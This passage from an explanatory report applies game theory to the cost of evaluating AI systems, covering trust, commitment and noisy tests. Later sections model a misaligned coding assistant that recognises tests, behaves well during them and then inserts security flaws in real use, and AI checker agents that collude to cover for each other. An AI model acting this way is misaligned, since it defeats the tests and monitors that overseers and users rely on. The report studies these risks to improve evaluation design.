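The evaluator would be willing to promise not to steal, but once the money is in the account, it has no reason to keep the promise if the password costs less than 100. A penalty would help more than a promise. If the evaluator were fined 60 for stealing with the right password, knowing the password would be worth 40 instead of 100, and the collaboration would be safe at any price above 40. With a fine of 100 or more, the evaluator would have no reason to buy the password at any positive price. In this game, legal penalties can therefore protect the collaboration just as a high evaluation cost does, provided that the authorities can detect thieves who guess right as well as those who guess wrong.

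### An option that hurts the player who holds it

In the Commitment Game, cheap simulation harms the evaluator alone, and nobody steals anything.

| | Developer plays Left | Developer plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator plays Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Evaluator plays Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Evaluator simulates** | 2 − *c*, 1 | 1 − *c*, 2 |

Without the last row, the developer gets one more from Left than from Right whatever the evaluator does, so the developer plays Left, the evaluator answers with Down, and the payoffs are (2, 1). But when the evaluator simulates, the developer gets 2 from Right and 1 from Left. The developer therefore prefers Right if the evaluator simulates more than half the time, and is indifferent at exactly half.

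Let *r* be the probability of Right. Up then gives the evaluator *r*, Down gives 2(1 − *r*), and simulating gives 2 − *r* − *c*. If the evaluator plays Up half the time and simulates the other half, the two must give it the same payoff, which requires *r* = 1 − *c*/2. Its payoff is then 1 − *c*/2 and the developer's is 2. Down would give the evaluator *c*, so it has no reason to switch as long as *c* ≤ 1 − *c*/2, which means *c* ≤ 2/3. At every cost up to 2/3, the game thus has an equilibrium with payoffs (1 − *c*/2, 2) alongside the original one with (2, 1).

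At a cost of 0.2, moving from the original equilibrium to the new one lowers the evaluator's payoff from 2 to 0.9 and raises the developer's from 1 to 2. Total welfare falls only from 3 to 2.9 because the developer's gain nearly offsets the evaluator's loss. Within the new equilibrium, the evaluator's payoff rises as the cost falls, from 2/3 at a cost of 2/3 towards 1 as the cost approaches zero. Restoring its payoff to 2 would require a subsidy of 1 per simulation.

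The evaluator can choose not to simulate, but that does not help it. If it always played Up, the developer would switch to Left and the evaluator would get zero. A promise to always play Down would give it a payoff of 2 if the developer believed it, but the promise is no more credible than in the two-firm market. If the evaluator expects the developer to play Right 90% of the time, playing Down gives it only 0.2, compared with 0.9 from its equilibrium strategy.

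As in Osborne's example, the harm comes from the other side's belief, in this case that the evaluator may look. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, separate the effect of this belief from the effect of looking. In their game, a leader moves first and chance decides whether the follower sees the move. The follower knows whether she can see it, but the leader knows only the odds. If the chance that she can see is two thirds or less, the game has one pure-strategy equilibrium, in which the leader plays cautiously and both get 6. If the chance is three quarters or more, the leader plays aggressively in the only pure-strategy equilibrium and gets 7. The follower then gets 2 whether or not she can see, because the leader plays the same way in both cases.

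The original equilibrium of the Commitment Game remains an equilibrium at every cost of zero or more, so the harm depends on which equilibrium the players reach. A third equilibrium marks the boundary between the two. In it, the developer plays Right with probability *c*, the evaluator plays Down half the time and simulates the other half, and the payoffs are (2 − 2*c*, 1). If the evaluator thinks the probability of Right is above *c*, it prefers simulating to playing Down, and enough simulation makes Right the developer's better choice. At a cost of 0.5, the evaluator prefers to simulate only if it thinks Right is more than 50 per cent likely. At a cost of 0.01, a probability just over 1 per cent is enough, and when simulation is free, any probability above zero is enough. Kovařík and colleagues say that the original equilibrium is then no longer *trembling-hand perfect*, meaning that it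 does not survive when players occasionally make mistakes.

*The Fragility of Commitment* finds that even a small observation cost can cancel a leader's advantage, which is a reason to still expect the original equilibrium. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer reply that such results require a follower with no uncertainty about what the leader will do. They think this is rare in practice, since the follower may be unsure of the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. In the Commitment Game, which view applies depends on whether the evaluator's doubt is larger than *c*. As *c* falls, less doubt is needed to exceed it, so the reply becomes stronger.

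Losing bargaining position does not necessarily make the evaluator worse off if the players were coordinating badly before. Suppose that two companies, the evaluator and the developer, need a common technical standard. The evaluator's favourite gives the evaluator 2 and the developer 1, the developer's favourite gives them 1 and 2, and a mismatch gives both nothing. The base game has one equilibrium for each standard and a third in which both companies randomise and expect only 2/3 each. If somebody subsidises simulation, only the equilibrium on the developer's favourite remains. Not counting the subsidy, the evaluator loses 1 if the companies would otherwise have chosen its favourite, but gains 1/3 if they would otherwise have randomised. This game is an example of Battle of the Sexes, and Kovařík and colleagues describe the same ambiguity there and in other games of mixed motives.

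### Paying for information in order to take money

In the unfair guessing game, each side picks a whole number from 1 to *N*. If the numbers match, the evaluator gains 1 and the developer loses 1. Otherwise, the payoffs are reversed. With ten numbers and no simulation, both pick at random. The evaluator wins one time in ten, so its expected payoff is −0.8 and the developer's is 0.8.

An evaluator who simulates always wins, which is worth 1.8 more than guessing blindly against a random number. At any cost below 1.8 it therefore simulates every time, and the payoffs are (1 − *c*, −1). Mixing simulation with blind guesses, as Alice mixes it with blind trust, is not stable here. A blind guess could be as good as simulating only if the developer favoured some number, and the evaluator would guess that number. The developer would then do better by switching to a number that the evaluator never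 guesses.

When the cost falls from just above 1.8 to 1.7, the evaluator's payoff rises from −0.8 to −0.7, but the developer's drops from 0.8 to −1, and total welfare falls from 0 to −1.7. The evaluator spends 1.7 units to gain 0.1 in a contest that creates no value. Below the 1.8 threshold, total welfare equals −*c*, so a further cut to 0.1 raises it to −0.1, although the developer's payoff stays at −1. Total welfare is therefore lowest when the cut stops just below the threshold, whereas in the Joint Project it keeps falling as the cost approaches zero.

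Proposition 22 of the 2023 paper extends part of this to every zero-sum game. If the equilibrium of the base game gives the evaluator *v* and the developer −*v*, then at every cost, and in every equilibrium of the simulation game, the evaluator gets at least *v* and the developer gets at most −*v*. The evaluator can still use the strategy that guaranteed it *v* in the base game. Because anything good for the evaluator in a zero-sum game is equally bad for the developer, an evaluator who responds as well as it can, with or without a forecast, holds the developer to −*v* or less.

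In a zero-sum game, the payments between the players cancel out, so their payoffs add up to minus the cost of simulation multiplied by the probability that the evaluator simulates. At any positive cost, the ability to simulate therefore never raises total welfare, and using it reduces the total. A regulator who cares about the total would have no reason to introduce this ability, unless the regulator also thinks the evaluator should have the money.

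### A cost that can be too low or too high

The appendix to the 2023 paper combines the Joint Project with unfair guessing into a game where simulation is no use if it is either free or prohibitively expensive. Either side can walk out, and then both get zero. If the evaluator trusts the developer, the developer chooses whether they play the Joint Project, for 100 each, or unfair guessing for a stake of 150, with so many numbers that a blind guess almost always fails. The paper's figures imply that a developer whose partner steals the profits gets 0 in this version, instead of −10.

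| | Developer picks the Joint Project | Developer picks unfair guessing | Developer walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator trusts** | 100, 100 | −150, 150 | 0, 0 |
| **Evaluator walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Evaluator simulates** | 200 − *c*, 0 | 150 − *c*, −150 | −*c*, 0 |

Both sides get zero whether simulation is impossible or free. If it is impossible, the developer prefers unfair guessing, and the evaluator foresees this and walks out. If it is free, the developer can't profit from unfair guessing. It can't profit from the Joint Project either, because the evaluator would take the money, so the developer walks out.

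Now let the cost be 101. Simulation is too expensive to be worth buying just for the password, which brings in an extra 100, but it is still worth buying if there is some danger of unfair guessing. Let *q* be the probability that the developer picks unfair guessing, and let *p* be the probability that the evaluator simulates instead of trusting. Simulation improves the evaluator's payoff by 100 in the Joint Project and by 300 in unfair guessing, before the cost. The evaluator is therefore indifferent if

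$$100(1-q) + 300q = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{c-100}{200}.$$

At a cost of 101, *q* is 1/200. The appendix gives 1/400 because it divides by 400 instead of 200. The developer gets 100(1 − *p*) from the Joint Project and 150 − 300*p* from unfair guessing, and these are equal when *p* is 1/4, as the paper says. The evaluator's payoff is 100 − 250*q*, or 98.75, and the developer's is 75. The paper also gives 75 for the developer and rounds the evaluator's payoff to 100, so the error doesn't affect its conclusion.

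This equilibrium exists at costs from 100 to 180. Above 180, unfair guessing would have to be so frequent that the evaluator would rather walk out. Below 100, the result depends on an assumption about the robbed developer's payoff. If that payoff is exactly zero, the developer is indifferent between being robbed and staying at home, and it might agree to the project anyway. If robbery leaves it even slightly worse off than staying at home, the game has the same mixed equilibrium as the Joint Project, with payoffs of *c* and 0.

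| Cost *c* | What the developer does | Evaluator's payoff | Developer's payoff | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | walks out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Joint Project half the time, otherwise walks out | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 101 | Joint Project, with unfair guessing 0.5% of the time | 98.75 | 75 | 173.75 |
| 140 | Joint Project, with unfair guessing 20% of the time | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 180 | Joint Project, with unfair guessing 40% of the time | 0 | 75 | 75 |
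| above 180 | unfair guessing if trusted, so the evaluator walks out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether lowering the cost of evaluation helps each side depends on where the cost starts and ends. A cut from 200 to 140 benefits both sides, and a cut from 140 to 101 benefits the evaluator without harming the developer. With a cut from 101 to 99, the developer loses its entire 75, while the evaluator gains a quarter of a unit and would probably welcome the change. The evaluator's own payoff starts to fall only when the cost drops further. These results assume that the two sides are in the better equilibrium. As in the trust game, both can also walk out, whatever the evaluation cost, because each expects the other to.

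Kovařík and colleagues observe that the developer would be better off if unfair guessing were riskier for it. If it lost 450 instead of 150 when the evaluator won, the evaluator would need to simulate only one time in ten to deter unfair guessing, and the developer's payoff would rise from 75 to 90. In the combined game, an honest developer loses its profits each time the evaluator simulates, so it benefits from anything that makes simulation less frequent. Bobble, by contrast, would gain nothing from a harsher penalty, because an honest Bobble earns 25 whether or not Alice simulates.

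The game needs an intermediate cost because one simulation reveals both which game the developer has picked and the password. If the evaluator could learn the developer's pick without also learning the password, it would trust the developer after seeing the Joint Project and walk out after seeing unfair guessing. The interaction would then be a trust game, in which a low cost helps both sides.

### Whether the examples are too contrived

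These four games were invented to show that cheaper evaluation can do harm. The forecasts are perfect, the evaluator robs its business partner whenever it gains by doing so, and the payoffs are round numbers chosen to illustrate the point. The games can therefore refute the claim that cheaper evaluation never does harm, but they can't show how often it does in practice.

These examples are more useful as descriptions of separate mechanisms, which real interactions mix together. The Joint Project isolates privacy. Some cooperation is safe only because one side cannot find out everything about the other, and Kovařík and colleagues list the tension with privacy and trade secrets among the limitations of relying on simulation. The Commitment Game isolates bargaining position, since the evaluator's ability to look changes only who has to adapt to whom. Unfair guessing isolates wasteful transfer,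 in which one party spends real resources to take money from the other. A company that gives a customer enough access to predict its purchasing agent exactly may face all three problems at once.

The privacy result also depends much less on the details than the start-up story suggests. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues attach a password stage to any two-player game that either side can opt out of. Three possible passwords are enough. If the developer has made a profit, a correct guess takes all of it plus one unit, and a wrong guess loses the evaluator twice what a correct guess would have gained. When the simulation cost *c* is low enough, the developer opts out with probability at least 1 − *c* in every equilibrium, even though opting out is worse for both players than any outcome of the original game. If the developer took part with probability above *c*, the expected gain from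 theft would exceed the cost of simulating, so the evaluator would always simulate and the developer would do better to stay out.

The assumption about forecasts matters more. The same paper shows that the harm disappears if simulation reveals only the probabilities with which a system will act, because a randomly generated password then stays secret. The privacy example therefore applies to a real system only to the extent that an evaluator could predict, copy or read out the secret, which ordinary testing of behaviour often would not allow. The bargaining example does not require this ability, because the developer in the Commitment Game wants the evaluator to see its move, and perfect prediction of random draws would not increase the developer's advantage.

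It is not yet known whether AI agents will often play games like these. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses how such agents differ strategically from humans and whether economists need new equilibrium concepts for them, and it cites work on agents that choose their actions by predicting those of other agents. It also notes that experiments with AI agents are cheap to run at scale and can use stakes that mirror those in the real setting. Researchers could therefore have agents play the Joint Project at costs of 150, 99 and 10, and check whether acceptance falls in proportion to the cost while the rate of simulation stays near 10/11.

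### Judging a proposed cut in the cost

The best place to start is the simulation row of the payoff table, which shows how the evaluator would act on what it learns, and therefore what the developer would most like it to see. An analyst can find the developer's highest payoff in that row and compare the outcome there, before subtracting the cost, with the outcome of the base game. For Bobble, the highest payoff comes from cooperating, which raises both sides' payoffs from zero to 25. The results differ in the other games.

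| Game | Outcome without evaluation | Outcome of the developer's best visible choice | Costs at which the equilibria change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Project | 100, 100 | 0, 0 (refuse) | 100 |
| Commitment Game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 (Right) | 2/3 |
| Unfair guessing, ten numbers | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 (any number) | 1.8 |
| Combined game | 0, 0 | 0, 0 (walk out) | 100 and 180 |

The comparison indicates where very cheap evaluation tends to lead and who it harms. It is exact if somebody subsidises simulation. It also holds when simulation is free, provided that no single response is best against everything the developer might do and that we ignore equilibria that cannot survive occasional mistakes. But it covers only the two ends of the cost range. In the combined game both ends give the same result, so the comparison misses the gains at intermediate costs.

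Who bears the harm from cheap simulation depends on whether the developer can refuse to play. In the Joint Project the developer can always fall back on zero, so much of the damage from very cheap simulation falls on the evaluator, which loses deals. In unfair guessing the developer has to play, and the evaluator keeps its gains. Suppose the developer could refuse that game too, leaving both sides with zero. At costs below 1.8 it would play with probability *c*/1.8, and the evaluator would simulate four times out of nine. The developer would then get 0 instead of −1. The evaluator would get −0.44*c*, which is still better than −0.8 but never more than zero, whereas it could win almost 1 if the developer had to play. A right to refuse protects the developer and removes most of the evaluator's reason to want cheap simulation, but it doesn't protect either side from losing a valuable collaboration.

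The last step is to compare the current and proposed costs with the thresholds. If the parties are now in an equilibrium without simulation, it survives as long as the cost stays above the value of information in that equilibrium. In the Joint Project, a fall from 5,000 to 150 changes nothing, but a fall from 101 to 99 halves total welfare. In other cases, such as the Commitment Game, the parties already play a pure-strategy equilibrium that survives at any positive cost. The analyst then has to look for new equilibria that the lower cost makes possible, and work out how much doubt about the developer's behaviour would move the parties to one of them.

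## Checking what the evaluation reveals

The thresholds so far are based on the assumption that one payment buys an exact forecast. Most real evaluations reveal less. An evaluator may learn only how often a system misbehaves, or may get an answer that is sometimes wrong. A lower price can then stop being beneficial or, in one kind of case, stop being harmful.

### When only the probabilities are visible

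In their 2024 paper on unpredictable randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues return to the trust game with slightly different payoffs. If Alice trusts the assistant, Bobble, and it cooperates, they get 20 each. If it defects, she loses 100 and it gains 100. If she walks out, both get zero. Simulation costs 2. With an exact forecast, the equilibrium has the same form as before. Bobble defects 2 per cent of the time, and the payoffs are 17.6 for Alice and 20 for Bobble.

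Now suppose the assistant uses a source of randomness that Alice can't reproduce. Simulating it then gives her only the probability *r* that it will cooperate. Trusting it is worth 20*r* − 100(1 − *r*), or 120*r* − 100, which is positive when *r* is above 5/6.

Bobble can exploit this. An assistant that cooperates 99 per cent of the time earns more than one that always cooperates, and an Alice who has simulated it will still trust it. The same is true of lower rates, down to 5/6. That is below the 85 per cent at which Alice would recover the 2 she paid to simulate, but she has already spent the fee when she decides whether to trust, so it doesn't affect her choice. At 5/6, Bobble earns 33.3 each time she trusts it, while she gains nothing from trusting and loses the fee. Alice can foresee this, so she never pays to simulate, and without simulation she walks out. Both get zero, and cutting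 the fee from 2 to 0.02 doesn't change that.

Alice would do better if she could commit to a pass mark. If she had to simulate every time and reject any assistant that cooperated less than 95 per cent of the time, Bobble would supply one that cooperated exactly 95 per cent of the time, for payoffs of 12 and 24. But once she has paid the fee, an assistant that cooperates 90 per cent of the time is still worth 8 to her, so Bobble will believe in the pass mark only if a law or a binding policy enforces it. Requiring the assistant to behave deterministically would also work, because every probability would then be zero or one, and learning the probabilities would give Alice an exact forecast.

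The failure extends beyond this table. Theorem 5.1 of the 2024 paper covers every finite game in which the developer's system sees the evaluator's action before choosing its own, and may choose any response unless another would be better for both sides. In such a game, revealing the system's probabilities never adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the base game. The proof generalises Bobble's reasoning. The developer picks the action it wants from the evaluator and programs the system to respond as harshly as possible to all the others. This doesn't lower the developer's payoff if the evaluator never takes those other actions. The developer can then make the desired action less rewarding until the evaluator gets only what it could have guaranteed itself. An evaluator who expects only that much has no reason to pay to see the system's probabilities.

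Lowering the cost of information about probabilities also can't remove a bad equilibrium. If the developer always submits the same system, the evaluator already knows its probabilities in equilibrium, so she gains nothing by looking. Every equilibrium of the base game therefore survives at every positive cost, including the mixed equilibria that an exact forecast would eliminate if its cost were low enough.

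### Partial trust restores some of the benefit

The result changes if Alice has a safer way to deal with Bobble. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that she could secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes but more secure banks. This would reduce both her profits and the amount that the assistant could steal.

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects | Alice's expected payoff at cooperation rate *r* |
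|---|---|---|---|
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 | 120*r* − 100 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 | 35*r* − 25 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Alice values full trust at least as much as partial trust only if 85*r* ≥ 75, that is, if *r* is at least 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. (The paper misprints this fraction.) Bobble prefers full trust, so lowering *r* to 5/6 is no longer worthwhile. At 75/85, Alice expects 5.88 from trusting the assistant, which she can set against the fee.

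The paper states that both sides profit at a cost of 2 but doesn't give the payoffs. To find them, suppose that Bobble usually submits the 88.2 per cent assistant and, with probability *q*, one that always defects. Alice either simulates or gives partial trust without looking. The two choices are worth the same to her against the usual assistant, apart from the fee. Against the defector, simulation saves her 25. She is therefore indifferent if 25*q* = *c*, which gives *q* = 8 per cent. Let *s* be the probability that she simulates. The usual assistant earns Bobble 29.41 if she simulates and 11.76 if she doesn't, while the defector earns zero and 25. Bobble is indifferent if

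$$29.41\,s + 11.76\,(1-s) = 25\,(1-s),$$

so *s* is 9/29, or about 31 per cent. The payoffs are 3.41 for Alice and 17.24 for Bobble. No other assistant would earn Bobble more. The best alternative cooperates 5/7 of the time, just enough for partial trust, and earns 14.29.

A lower cost *c* now helps Alice again. Her payoff is 5.88 − 1.24*c*, while Bobble's stays at 17.24. The equilibrium disappears at costs above 4.76, where Alice would rather walk out. Even when simulation costs little, she gets much less than an exact forecast would give her, because most of Bobble's defections come from the assistant that she knowingly accepts.

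Investing less money would not have the same effect. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps in a general class of partial-trust games, provided that full cooperation gives the developer a high enough payoff and that some cautious option has a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. If Alice halved her stake, her payoffs would be 10 or −50, which is the same ratio as full trust, and Bobble could again push her payoff down to zero.

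The assistant must also be unable to tell how far she trusts it. If it could, Bobble would program it to defect whenever she trusted it only partially. The cautious option would then be worthless, and the required cooperation rate would fall back to 5/6, as Theorem 5.1 implies. A user who gives an AI agent limited permissions is in this weaker position if the agent can see the limits and adjust its behavior to them.

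When players need to coordinate, learning the assistant's probabilities can be worth the cost even without a cautious option. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bobble must each choose one of two joint ventures, and both get 0 if their choices differ. Staying out gives 1. If they choose the same venture, they play a trust game in which Alice can walk out and keep 9 in one venture or 10 in the other. Without simulation, both stay out. With it, Bobble can still hold Alice to what she would get by walking out, but that is now 9 or 10 instead of 1, so she has a reason to find out which venture Bobble will choose. When simulation costs 2, one equilibrium gives her about 7.8 and Bobble about 21.7.

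### When less information is better

Revealing only probabilities keeps the random password in the Joint Project secret, so cheap simulation no longer destroys the collaboration. Theorem 5.11 of the 2024 paper shows that in some games, revealing probabilities adds an equilibrium that is better for both players, while revealing actions does not. The proof adds a password stage to the partial-trust game. Bobble opts out when exact forecasts are cheap, but revealing only probabilities keeps the gains from partial trust.

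| Game and cost | No evaluation | Exact actions revealed | Only probabilities revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, *c* = 2 | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Trust game with partial trust, *c* = 2 | 0, 0 | 17.6, 20 | 3.4, 17.2 |
| Joint Project, *c* = 10 | 100, 100 | 10, 0 | 100, 100 |

The table shows the better equilibrium where there are several. It also suggests caution about requiring systems to be deterministic. Such a requirement would make cheap evaluation work in the trust game, but it would expose the password in the Joint Project. A developer would want the rule to cover how the system treats its partner but not how it generates its keys.

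### Evaluations that are sometimes wrong

The economist Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, found that even slight noise in observing a first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first.

The two-firm market shows why. With perfect observation, the developer makes 6 units and the evaluator cuts back to 3. Now suppose the evaluator sees the developer's output correctly 99 per cent of the time. If it is certain that the developer will make 6, it will treat any report of 4 as a mistake and still make 3. The developer could then switch to 4 and earn 20 instead of 18. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is for both firms to make 4 and earn 16 each, as they would if neither could observe the other's output. In this market, a small error rate would give the evaluator back the 7 units of profit it lost to free information.

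Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. As long as the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the market, the developer makes 6 units 99 per cent of the time and 4 units otherwise. A report of 4 is then equally likely to be true or mistaken, so the evaluator is willing to randomise after seeing it. If the evaluator responds by making 4 units about 51 per cent of the time, the developer has no reason to change its mixture. The payoffs are about 9.06 and 17.97, almost the same as the 9 and 18 under perfect observation.

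Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, found the same split between pure and mixed equilibria when observation is costly. In both cases, the split arises because nobody needs to observe a choice that is perfectly predictable.

Theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium people will play. In a laboratory test of the noisy version, some subjects saw the first mover's action perfectly, while others received one of two noisy signals, and all had ample opportunity to learn. In both noisy games, play converged close to the outcome with perfect observation, which favours van Damme and Hurkens over Bagwell. An evaluator that would lose from a developer's visible commitment, as in this market or the Commitment Game, should therefore not rely on small errors to protect it. The evidence is weaker for a single large transaction, where neither side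 can learn from earlier rounds.

In a trust game, errors limit how much a lower price can achieve. Go back to full trust or nothing, with payoffs of 20 and 100, and suppose that simulation reports the wrong action with probability *ε*. If Alice follows the report, an honest assistant sometimes loses the deal and a dishonest one sometimes gets through. She is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when Bobble defects with probability

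$$q = \frac{c + 20\varepsilon}{100 - 80\varepsilon}.$$

With a cost of 2 and an error rate of 5 per cent, Bobble defects 3.1 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, and Alice's payoff falls from 17.6 to 16.25. If simulation becomes almost free, Bobble's defection rate falls only to about 1 per cent. If defections were rarer than that, a report of defection would be so likely to be false that Alice would ignore it, and so would have no reason to simulate.

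An evaluation with too high an error rate is useless, however little it costs. Defecting earns Bobble five times as much as cooperating when Alice trusts the assistant. To deter defection, Alice must be at least five times as likely to trust an honest assistant as a dishonest one. A simulation with error rate *ε* can achieve a ratio of at most (1 − *ε*)/*ε*, which is below five once *ε* exceeds one in six. An analyst can make the same comparison for a real evaluation, using its error rates and how many times as much the developer would earn by defecting as by cooperating. If the evaluation fails this check, improving its accuracy will help more than lowering its cost.

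### Tests that a system may recognise

The errors considered so far are accidental, but a system that behaves well because it knows it is being tested produces errors that always favour the developer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which observation makes no difference. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it could replace any program it submits with another that looks identical to the other player but takes any action it likes in the real interaction. If both players can do this, the pure-strategy equilibria have the same outcomes as those of the base game. If only one can, that player still takes its best response to the other's action in every pure-strategy equilibrium, so an assistant with undetectable deviations would rob Alice whenever she trusted it.

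Duclaux and colleagues point out that black-box tests show only how a program behaves on chosen inputs, so it could deviate undetected on any other input. Such tests can deter misconduct only if the program can't tell test inputs from those it meets in real use.

Kovařík and colleagues give a numerical example in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it finds no misconduct, uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it has the goal of inserting security flaws into the code it writes. In their naïve case, a misaligned assistant has a fixed 1 per cent chance of inserting a flaw in each test or use. A misaligned assistant would almost certainly fail at least one test, and an assistant that passed them all would have less than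 a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned.

A strategic assistant chooses how often to misbehave. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use, gains 1 from each flaw in real use, and gains nothing from honest work or from being rejected. If it inserts a flaw with probability *p* each time, its expected payoff is

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p.$$

This is highest at *p* = 1/1001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes it inserts about ten flaws. If it can recognise every test, it behaves perfectly throughout testing and then inserts a flaw every time.

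Between these extremes, the assistant may occasionally get a clue about whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues describe a model in which each input either reveals for certain whether it is a test or reveals nothing. Suppose the tests contain no clues, but 1 per cent of the real tasks are recognisably real. The assistant then behaves well whenever it is unsure, so it passes every test, and it inserts about 100 flaws in tasks it knows are real. With these payoffs, this is its best policy if more than one real task in 1,001 is recognisable.

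| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Flaws in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Strategic, can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Strategic, sure of being in real use 1% of the time | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Strategic, always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

Suppose that tests become ten times cheaper and the company spends the same budget on 10,000 of them. If the assistant can't recognise tests, the expected number of flaws falls from ten to one, although the assistant still has a 37 per cent chance of passing. If it can wait for clues, or always recognises tests, nothing changes. Each test is cheaper, but the company is no closer to learning what the assistant will do, so the evaluation cost has not fallen in the sense that matters for the simulation game.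 A company that mistook the case in the last row for the case in the first would also believe its risk was thousands of times smaller than it is. Companies could realistically make this mistake, since some current models do recognise tests.

Clues in the tests themselves have a different effect. If many tests are recognisable as tests but real tasks are never recognisable as real, an input without clues is probably a real task. The assistant may then misbehave on such an input, so any test that is realistic enough can catch it, and adding tests helps. An evaluator therefore needs to make tests more realistic and to keep real use free of anything that could not appear in a test.

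Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen, who introduced this model of clues, distinguish two benefits of testing. *Screening* keeps out some of the bad systems, and *disciplining* makes those that get through behave better. When the assistant can't recognise tests, the 1,000 tests do both, because they keep it out 63 per cent of the time and reduce its flaws from 10,000 to ten when it gets through. If the assistant's rate of misconduct is fixed, tests can only screen.

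Testing can deter all misconduct that the evaluator can recognise, provided the assistant gains something from honest work. In the model with 1,000 indistinguishable tests, the assistant never misbehaves if an honest task is worth more than 1/1001 as much to it as a flaw. The same rule explains why five tests were enough for an assistant that earned 25 from honesty and 150 from theft. The rule doesn't cover harm that looks like compliance, which Kovařík and colleagues add as a third option for the assistant. A misaligned assistant would always prefer this option to honest work, and repeating the same tests more cheaply doesn't help because they can't detect the harm.

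All these models require *imperfect recall*. If the system could remember whether it had already been tested, it could work out where it is. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* examines how hard it is to find the best strategy for such a system. The problem is NP-hard in general, and a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny examples. Across 61 benchmark problems, a family of methods called regret matching usually found good strategies much faster than standard optimisers, but could not guarantee that no better strategy exists. An evaluator can therefore use these methods to find ways a strategic system might beat a proposed set of tests, but not to show that none exist.

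### When both sides are simulated

Alice can simulate Bobble's assistant, but the assistant can't simulate her. If AI agents represent both sides, a device could simulate the whole interaction and show both agents the result before they act. A single such simulation does not help them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After seeing the result, both agents know they are in the real world, where their actions can't affect the other's choice, so they defect.

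Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, whose agents may watch another, and so on. At each level, the device runs a further simulation with probability *p* and otherwise makes the agents act immediately, so the chain eventually ends. The agents can't tell which level they are on, and they care only about the real-world outcome. The main theorem is that this setup is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly with a discount factor of *p*. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real interaction to the last.

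The equivalence explains how cooperation becomes possible. Suppose that each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. Each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection in the simulations below it. An agent that defects gets 3 if it is in the real world, which has probability 1 − *p*. Otherwise, the agents above it see the defection and respond in kind, so it gets 0. Cooperating gives it 2, which is at least as good whenever *p* is 1/3 or more. When *p* is 1/3, the device runs only half a simulation per interaction on average. The model has no evaluation cost, but this figure suggests that the cost of a simulation need not be tiny for cooperation to be worthwhile.

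Better outcomes are possible but not guaranteed. When *p* is close enough to one, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to can be an equilibrium. That includes lopsided deals in which one agent must accept occasional exploitation, and outcomes worse for both than those of the original game. Kovarik and colleagues reply that both parties must agree to use the device, and will probably agree only if each expects to gain. This is reasonable where participation is voluntary, but less convincing if a regulator or a dominant platform imposes the device. The theorem also requires simulations that the agents can't recognise, which is at least as demanding as the equivalent condition for tests.

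### Degrees of transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also study the Prisoner's Dilemma when two programs have partial information about each other. Each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing. The *transparency level* is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 to 1. Each program also has a level of caution, which is the minimum probability it must give to opponents it would be willing to cooperate with before it cooperates.

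In experiments with a library of eight programs, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution set at 0.8 and information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information came from similarities in the programs' code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

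Improving evaluation can thus have no visible effect for a long time and then a large one, much as small changes in cost matter only near a breakpoint. The thresholds depend on the eight programs and on how the researchers constructed the partial information. The results for two pairs of programs also assume an answer to an unsolved question about the length of mathematical proofs. If that assumption is wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold.

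Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger. The programs stand for AI agents meant to check each other's work, and cooperating means covering up for each other at the expense of the people who rely on the checks. Greater transparency therefore benefits both players in the game but harms the people outside it. A designer would want to make the agents easy for humans to evaluate while keeping the agents' information about each other below the threshold.

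## Checking how other people respond when information becomes cheap

Even a perfectly accurate evaluation can leave people worse off, because they change their plans as soon as its cost is low enough for someone to use it. In the Joint Project, the developer began to refuse good deals once the cost was low enough for its partner to evaluate. Economists have found similar reactions in insurance, trade and employment. Typically, an arrangement worked only while people had limited information, and making information easier to get gives someone a reason to abandon it. An analyst should therefore check which existing arrangements depend on ignorance before supporting a lower evaluation cost.

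### News that arrives before people can insure

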